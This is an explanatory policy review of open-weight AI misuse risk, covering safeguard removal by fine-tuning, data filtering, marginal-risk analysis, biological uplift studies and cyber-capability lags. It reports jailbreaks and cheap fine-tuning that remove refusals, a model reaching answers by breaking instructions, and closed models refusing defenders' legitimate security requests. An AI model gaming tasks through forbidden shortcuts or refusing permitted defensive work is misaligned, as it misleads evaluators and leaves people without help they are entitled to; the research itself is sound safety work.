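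Researchers often measure the effort needed to remove a model's safeguards in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Those who design defences to be added after the main training often report that these withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. When other teams attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, except for some that lasted longer but tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without changing them, so an attacker only has to remove the wrapper.

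Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that there is none to recover later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a complete collection of text and others on filtered versions. The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In the two-stage version, a small language model then judged the flagged documents and removed those it classed as dangerous. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

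The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers would be harmless. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, over ten times more than models with defences added after training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

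This is strong evidence that the approach can work, but only under certain conditions. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it could answer half of the biology questions, so a much larger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a defence added after training helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

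According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can quickly relearn. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. Nobody knows yet whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack computer systems without also removing its ability to defend them, since both depend on much the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, but may also reduce useful abilities.

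Even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, the attacker's main difficulty would be finding suitable training text, and researchers don't know how hard that is.

Few developers have published tests of what their models can do after being fine-tuned for harmful purposes. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running such a test before release. Moonshot decided to reduce the exploit-writing ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the company made that change after the main training, research on other models suggests that a determined user could reverse much of it.

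## Measuring the added risk of open models against what already exists

Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model gains little if a search engine, an older program or a closed model would have helped just as much. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add to the risk already posed by closed models and older technology. An analyst estimates the risk with the open model available and subtracts the risk without it.

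Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, cite the same idea in European transport regulation, which has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute (total) risk. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to have good figures on their likelihood, but an analyst may still be able to judge whether a new tool makes one more likely.

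### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies it to one misuse vector at a time, meaning one specific way of doing harm:

1. Threat identification: describe the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
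2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Existing defences: describe the technical and legal protections already in place, such as spam filters or criminal laws, and how well they work.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: look for signs that open models add something that other tools don't provide or that current defences don't stop.
5. Ease of defending: estimate how defences could adapt, including with the help of open models.
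6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

An analysis that skips the second and third steps can easily overestimate the fourth. For example, a language model can write fraudulent emails cheaply, but a spam filter can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. If the filters work well, the model adds less risk than the number of emails would suggest.

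### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and call both analyses preliminary. In one, lone hackers, small groups or states use models to search automatically for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker break into software or disrupt it.

Attackers can already find software flaws without open models. They have long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it fails, and they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. The existing defences are also substantial. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

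Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models, or whether the provider of a closed model would notice such use. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same code containing a real, recently reported flaw, and both detected that the program might copy more data into a block of memory than would fit.

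Defence looked comparatively easy because defenders have better access to their own systems and can use models too. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. For the last step, Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

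They concluded that the marginal risk was low in February 2024. That was a reasonable judgement at the time, but it is a poor guide to the risk from stronger models. The lack of known cases of misuse is weak evidence, since an attacker who runs a model privately leaves few traces for researchers to find. Seger and colleagues disagree with the assumption about the balance between attack and defence, because they expect more capable models to favour attackers. Moonshot's decision to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits suggests that by 2026 the assumption no longer looked safe.

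### Sexual images of real people

The other case concerns people who alter or generate sexual images of someone without that person's consent. They may act alone or in groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and their victims include acquaintances and public figures.

People made non-consensual sexual images before open foundation models existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. By 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Some perpetrators use such images for extortion, and victims suffer psychologically. Defences were weak because the software was already widespread and ran on ordinary computers. Some open-source communities discouraged this use, with limited effect. Social media companies could remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known ones across several platforms.

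Here, clear evidence showed that open models added to the risk. People had used them over the previous two years to make vast numbers of images. They could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the tuned model, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. The developer of a closed image generator can enforce rules against such images, but users of an open one can easily get round them. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents with identifiable harm.

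Kapoor and colleagues also expected defence to be hard. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, but it is feasible to act against models tuned specifically for this purpose and against the distribution of the images. They doubted that the penalties legislators had proposed would work well against people using anonymous or encrypted channels. Among the uncertainties, they noted that people would keep misusing the models already released even if later ones had robust safeguards.

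Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for making convincing images of a chosen person, but lower for finding software flaws. Open weights are equally hard to withdraw and monitor in both cases. The risks differ because attackers already had good alternatives for finding software flaws but not for making such images, and because defenders were much better prepared against software attacks.

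### How the baseline changes the answer

Even for image generators, the added risk can almost disappear with a different baseline. An open generator makes the abuse much easier than Photoshop does, and it also adds a lot of risk compared with a closed generator whose safeguards work. But it may add hardly any compared with an earlier open generator of similar quality, because copies of the earlier one are still in use.

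OpenAI's researchers used two of these baselines before the company released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open models. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about equal to o3 on average and three to five points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1. The release therefore seemed to extend what open models could do slightly, without adding much to what closed models could already do.

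The researchers compared the open release with a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. This assumes that o3's safeguards fail completely, so the release looks less risky than it would in a comparison with o3 as customers used it. But they did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated the difference.

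The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, set a more demanding test in the report on open weights that the October 2023 executive order had requested. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of closed models, other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and open models already in circulation. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for equally risky alternatives. It added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

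Most commenters to NTIA supported a focus on marginal risk, among them Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, Partnership on AI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency found it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models and gather evidence, but did not call for restrictions.

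*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk over the baseline in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The scores of seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to assess one earlier study for each of seven misuse vectors: Hazell on spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks, Musser on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone on scams with cloned voices, Lakatos on sexual images made without consent, and Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse material. They judged whether each study had covered each step fully, partly or not at all.

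| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | Ease of defending | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Seger and colleagues | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Musser | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Gopal and colleagues | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
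| Lakatos | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Thiel and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Nearly all the studies described the threat well. Four of the seven offered no evidence of added risk, and only the study by Thiel and colleagues was complete. They first measured the existing problem and found that less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then showed that most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion models and that people had disabled the watermarks meant to identify it. They explained how large numbers of such images would make it harder for investigators to find real children in danger.

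Kapoor and colleagues assessed only the Seger paper's discussion of cyberattacks. They gave it partial credit for the threat because it described the creation of malware (harmful software), but only in very broad terms and without identifying the attackers. They gave it no credit for existing risk because it did not discuss how common malware attacks were or how much damage they did. It got partial credit for existing defences because it mentioned payments to people who report flaws but did not examine how well these payments work.

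Seger and colleagues' paper again got no credit for added risk. They gave no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks by helping people create malware, and did not compare open models with the internet or with closed models with bypassed safeguards. The paper got partial credit for ease of defending because it discussed payments for reporting flaws and the value of open models for safety research, but not how far such measures would reduce the added risk. It got no credit for uncertainty because Seger and colleagues called the balance between attack and defence tentative but did not analyse it for cybersecurity or say what resources the most worrying attackers would have.

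Kapoor and colleagues explain that a study with an incomplete score does not, on its own, demonstrate that open models increase risk. The study may still be correct, and its score does not show that the risk is low. The seven studies are not a representative sample, and some never set out to compare open models with anything else.

Seger and colleagues were writing mainly about models that did not exist yet, so they could not have shown that those models had contributed to attacks. But they could have described the malware attacks of 2023, the defences against them and the attackers they had in mind, so it is fairer to criticise them for leaving these out. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for vulnerability detection, but they say malware needs a separate analysis, so their finding doesn't answer the Seger paper's concern about it.

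### What the six steps leave out

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the added benefits or include what people would lose if the model stayed closed. Whether a marginal risk is worth accepting depends on what the release offers in return as well as on the size of the risk.

The method also covers only risks that someone has already thought of. This is more of a problem for a model with new abilities than for one that resembles its predecessors, because the analyst may not know which threats to examine. The six steps can show that several organisations need to act together, but they don't ensure that this happens. To reduce the sexual images, for example, the developers of image generators would have to coordinate with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI,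 where people share tuned models.

### Who should have to provide the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to fund independent research on the risks. They say governments can consider further measures once there is less uncertainty about a misuse vector, if the marginal risk proves significant. Until then, they want governments to place heavy burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Seger and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer of a highly capable model, who they say should hold the weights back at first and plan for the possibility of extreme risks.

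The main objection to waiting for evidence is that it may come too late. NTIA points out that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release, when developers can no longer withdraw an open model.

This is a good argument for a delay, but it doesn't establish when the delay should end. No test can rule out every future misuse, so a developer who waited for certainty would never release anything. Waiting also prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable model, and only a comparison with existing models can show whether they can. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm.

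Analysts can follow Kapoor and colleagues' approach without waiting for harm to happen. They can describe the attackers, the existing risk and the defences before a model is released. Kapoor and colleagues are also willing to consider speculative threats if researchers explain why the results would apply more generally. Tests such as OpenAI's can show before release what a model might do after harmful fine-tuning, but they measure ability rather than harm, and a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result.

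Kapoor and colleagues are less even-handed about what should happen while evidence is missing. They acknowledge that the economic benefits of open models are largely undocumented and ask competition regulators to measure them. If both the risks and the benefits are uncertain, the six steps alone don't justify allowing releases by default. That default depends on a separate judgement about whether it would be worse to wrongly allow a release or to wrongly restrict one. It is easier to defend for a model that closely resembles others already available than for one with a new and potentially catastrophic ability.

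Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Elizabeth Seger all belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There, Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one way to evaluate open releases, but stress that it is complex to estimate and depends on context. They write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open models without evaluating the risks, including the risk that people will fine-tune them and remove their safeguards. This recommendation makes developers responsible for producing evidence but doesn't specify how much is enough.

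### How small increases add up

A series of releases can create a large risk even if each adds only a little. Suppose ten open models are released in turn, and each raises the risk of some harm by 5 per cent over the level before its release. After the tenth, the risk is about 1.63 times the original level (1.05 to the tenth power). A regulator who stopped only releases that added more than 10 per cent to the current risk would allow all ten. If the regulator instead compared each release with the original level, the second would exceed the limit, because it would bring the total increase to 10.25 per cent.

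Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open release against the previous one as a "slippery slope". *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the criticism more harshly. A developer can make each increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps. Fifty releases adding just under 1 per cent each would have the same total effect as the ten in the illustration. Risk also grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent, although every company can call its own share small.

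A reader of the post replied with an invented example in which the last developer adds little risk because the total is already very high. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89 per cent, compared with 86 per cent if there were only two developers. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points to a risk that nobody would call acceptable.

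This criticism applies more to some later uses of the six steps than to the steps as Kapoor and colleagues wrote them. The second and third steps describe a world without any open foundation models, so an analyst following them would count the combined effect of all open releases. An analyst misses the increases when the baseline is the latest open model, as in one of the gpt-oss comparisons. A baseline of closed models can also hide them, because closed models become more capable over time.

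Defences may improve as well, so the method includes a step on how easily they can adapt. If better defences cut the risk by 5 per cent after each of the ten releases in the illustration, the risk would end about 2.5 per cent below its original level. But this depends on defenders keeping pace, and assessors have to check at each release whether they have.

Measuring added risk against a fixed baseline would show how much risk has increased in total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

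Companies have reasons to resist a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, notes in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. It also doesn't account for changes in threats that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline reflects current conditions better, but it lets accepted risk rise gradually ("risk creep"), and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

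A developer could use both baselines, since they serve different purposes. Comparing a model with the latest available models shows how much harm the developer could prevent by holding it back. If theRisk baseline is instead a fixed date, the comparison shows how far the total risk has risen since then, and whether governments or the industry as a whole need to act.

### Marginal risk in company and industry frameworks

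Developers now also use the concept to decide how well to protect closed models. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI added several conditions, including that the overall risk of severe harm must not rise meaningfully.

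A dangerous open model cannot be withdrawn once released, so it stays in the baseline against which every other developer measures added risk. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a second unsafe model would add as little risk as this reasoning suggests. It would add little only if attackers knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. These conditions may not hold if the first model is little known or needs expensive hardware. Comparison with competitors also lets the least careful company set the standard. Williams and colleagues remark that no airline could expect a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

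*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, lowered Google DeepMind's score partly because the company's framework let it justify deployment by comparison with competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines, which can hide a rise in absolute risk.

Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by fixing the baseline in advance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes attacks such as ransomware against a small business. Its method is to estimate the risk twice, first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help, and then assuming that all attackers in the scenario make full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk of AI in general. Isolating the effect of open weights would require another comparison.

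Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, have published a guide for developers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models. The amount of scrutiny then depends on how capable the new model is:

- If it exceeds the best closed models, it needs the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
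- If it is roughly equal to them, it needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- If it is well below them, simpler tests and self-regulation by the industry and the open-source community are enough.

This saves effort on weak models, but it has the usual problem of a moving baseline. When closed models improve quickly, a model that once needed intensive testing may qualify for simpler tests without becoming any less dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with "red lines", unacceptable outcomes such as certain biological or cyber threats. If a model crosses one, they say the developer should suspend its release regardless of what other models are available. They also want developers to review their thresholds periodically, because small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases.

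Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues also considered it unclear how much risk open models would add compared with closed ones, and cited the Kapoor paper on this point.

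## Evidence on biological and cyber misuse

In 2023 and early 2024, three groups of researchers tested whether a language model could help someone plan a biological attack. Two compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon without this comparison, so it could not measure added risk as Kapoor and colleagues defined it.

### The hackathon with Llama 2

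Gopal and colleagues studied what could happen if a developer published the weights of a far more capable model that reliably refused dangerous requests. No such model existed, so they used Llama-2-70B to imitate one. Seventeen people from the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, each played a bioterrorist who openly stated their aims and asked how to obtain the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because people today have partial immunity to it, so releasing it would very probably not start a pandemic.

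The participants questioned two versions of the model and could also search the web. One was Meta's own chat model. Outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything. The researchers spent another $20 training Spicy on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

Meta's version almost always refused such blatant requests, as a future model with reliable safeguards would. Spicy nearly always tried to help. None of the participants gathered all the information they needed in one to three hours, although one came very close. Several learned that the plan would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. The researchers then followed the easiest route themselves and needed only 30 minutes with Spicy, but they could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

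The hackathon partly supports the warning about future open models, because removing the safeguards was cheap and effective. However, it is weak evidence that a model helps a would-be attacker more than the web does, because no participants used the web alone.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that they were claiming models make it quicker to judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to try what looks easy, not that models supply information people can't find elsewhere. This is plausible, but the study had no internet-only group to test it. Their own observation that participants lost considerable time to invented references and false facts counts against it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for research on catastrophic risks, funded the work.

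### Two studies with an internet-only group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a longer exercise run at RAND, a US research institute. Small teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a large-scale biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member had up to 80 hours. Judges scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale.

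In RAND's study, plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams with only the internet, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. Scores were 0.12 points higher with one model and 0.56 points lower with the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. DailyAI reports that no team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

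The exercise could have missed a modest effect. AI CERTs gives a p-value of 0.64 for the average difference, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. A rough calculation from that figure gives a plausible range from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that their results were sensitive to who was in each team. A separate team that specialised in getting round safeguards earned the highest score, but one team is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

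A week after RAND announced its results, OpenAI (2024) reported a test of its own model, GPT-4, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists among them got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

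OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. Each half of each group had about 25 people, so the result is compatible with no effect or with a fairly useful one. OpenAI was testing its own product and had reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but the biologists' scores leaned toward an uplift.

| | Gopal and colleagues | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
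| Question | Do safeguards still matter once the weights are public? | Do models make attack plans more viable? | Does GPT-4 make answers more accurate? |
| Participants | 17, from novices to graduate students | Small teams of researchers | 50 biologists and 50 students |
| Comparison | Model with and without safeguards | Internet alone | Internet alone |
| Result | Safeguards easily removed; nobody got complete information | No measurable difference | Small gains, not conclusive |

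The two controlled studies support what Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, that nobody had shown open models to add much biological risk. They provide little evidence about later models, because the participants used models from 2023, which often invented facts. An effect that depends on accurate advice could appear once such mistakes become rare, and Mouton warned against reading the result as a forecast. The studies also measured only what people could write down. Someone with a good plan may still fail in a laboratory, and a model that doesn't improve the plan might still help a novice whose experiment has gone wrong.

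### The forecast for 2025 and 2026

For those later models, Seger and colleagues relied on Anthropic's forecast that biological misuse could become a serious risk in 2025 or 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user, as highly capable in biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI believed the system might meaningfully help novices do biological harm.

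Neither company had observed any such harm. They added protections because their tests could no longer rule it out, and OpenAI had already said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was not acceptable to wait for an incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The classifications fit the dates in the forecast, but they reflect caution at two companies, one of which had made the forecast.

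*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a more direct test. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out a set of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. They registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent assessors judged the work. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were brief.

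Four of the 77 people with access to models (about 5 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (about 7 per cent). The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

The trial is the best evidence so far that a model's good scores on biology tests don't mean it can make a novice competent in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that models don't help at all. So few people finished that even if ten had done so with a model, twice as many as without one, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also tested only the early part of the forecast period, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. It did not measure the effect on trained biologists, who may need less help and make better use of it.

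By mid-2026, open models had probably reached the level of general ability that had worried the closed developers a year before. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released five months after ChatGPT agent. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

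All of this evidence concerns what models can do and what they refuse to do, and it includes no actual biological attack involving an open or closed model.

### How far open models trail in cyber tests

Cyber ability is easier to test than biological ability because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice target worked. By 2026, testers were trying far more than the single piece of code that Kapoor and colleagues tried, and could ask how many months an open model took to match the attacks of a leading closed one.

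The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the most detailed answer in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a technical non-expert to eight that usually require over ten years' experience in security. It then matched each open-weight model with the closed model that had the most similar success rate and counted the months between their releases.

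Other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and cross without human help. One range imitates a 32-step attack on a company across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten runs.

CAISI separately compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compared the next version, GLM-5.3, with Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 on an index of several cyber tests.

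| Tester | Open model | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Several, released January to September 2025 | Frontier models of the time | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
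| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier in early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview, nearly | 4–5 months |

The last lag is calculated from the release dates. The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. Anthropic tested only exploit building, a skill for which Z.ai had specifically trained its model, while Epoch AI combined several tests. AISI trusts its range results less than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer ranges and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

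These figures don't show how an attack would go against a well-defended company, because AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize models for setting off alarms. But the testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since the testers just asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

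At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker content with easy targets could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and found it "significantly below" the newest cyber-capable models.

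### What GLM-5.3 can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports the main results of Anthropic's comparison of the two models. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs web programs in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 other tasks, which required taking full control of an open-source program, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent; GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

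The gaps between the two models are too small to show that either is better. Both failed most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. In another test, one of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and used them together in a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

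The models differed much more in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fine-tuning could remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether for about $1,200, compared with $200 for Llama 2 three years before. GLM-5.3 therefore gives attackers who can't defeat a closed model's safeguards an ability they did not have. This is the kind of evidence of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found missing in 2024, although it comes from simulations.

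Anthropic and Z.ai both had something to gain from describing GLM-5.3 as a skilled attacker. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with it, and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that other developers would soon catch up. For Z.ai, high scores attract customers, including security companies. In August it reported a score of 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

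Testers that don't sell competing models broadly agreed about GLM-5.3's cyber ability. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Epoch AI also ranked it first among open models. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular saw it complete multi-stage attacks but also caught it breaking instructions. This is a reason to be careful with raw scores, because a model that reaches an answer by a forbidden shortcut has not shown that it can do the task.

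### Whether defenders kept the better tools

The low risk that Kapoor and colleagues found depended partly on defenders keeping the better tools. A chosen group of defenders had that advantage with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before any open model could do comparable work. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. By its figures, that lag shrank from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026.

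Many defenders were not in the chosen group, and closed models sometimes refuse to help them. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused security requests from its author's team. Hugging Face had a similar experience after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, and used GLM-5.2 for its defence instead. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it is not a neutral source, but its case shows that a safeguard can delay a defender during an attack and that a company can cause an incident without releasing any weights.

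Even a defender with the best tool has to get the fix to users. Mozilla, like other open-source developers, publishes the corrected code for its Firefox browser before the update reaches people's computers. An attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong and attack anyone who hasn't updated yet. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used this method to write exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, partly because patches can be delivered quickly. That advantage shrinks if an open model can write an exploit before users install the patch.

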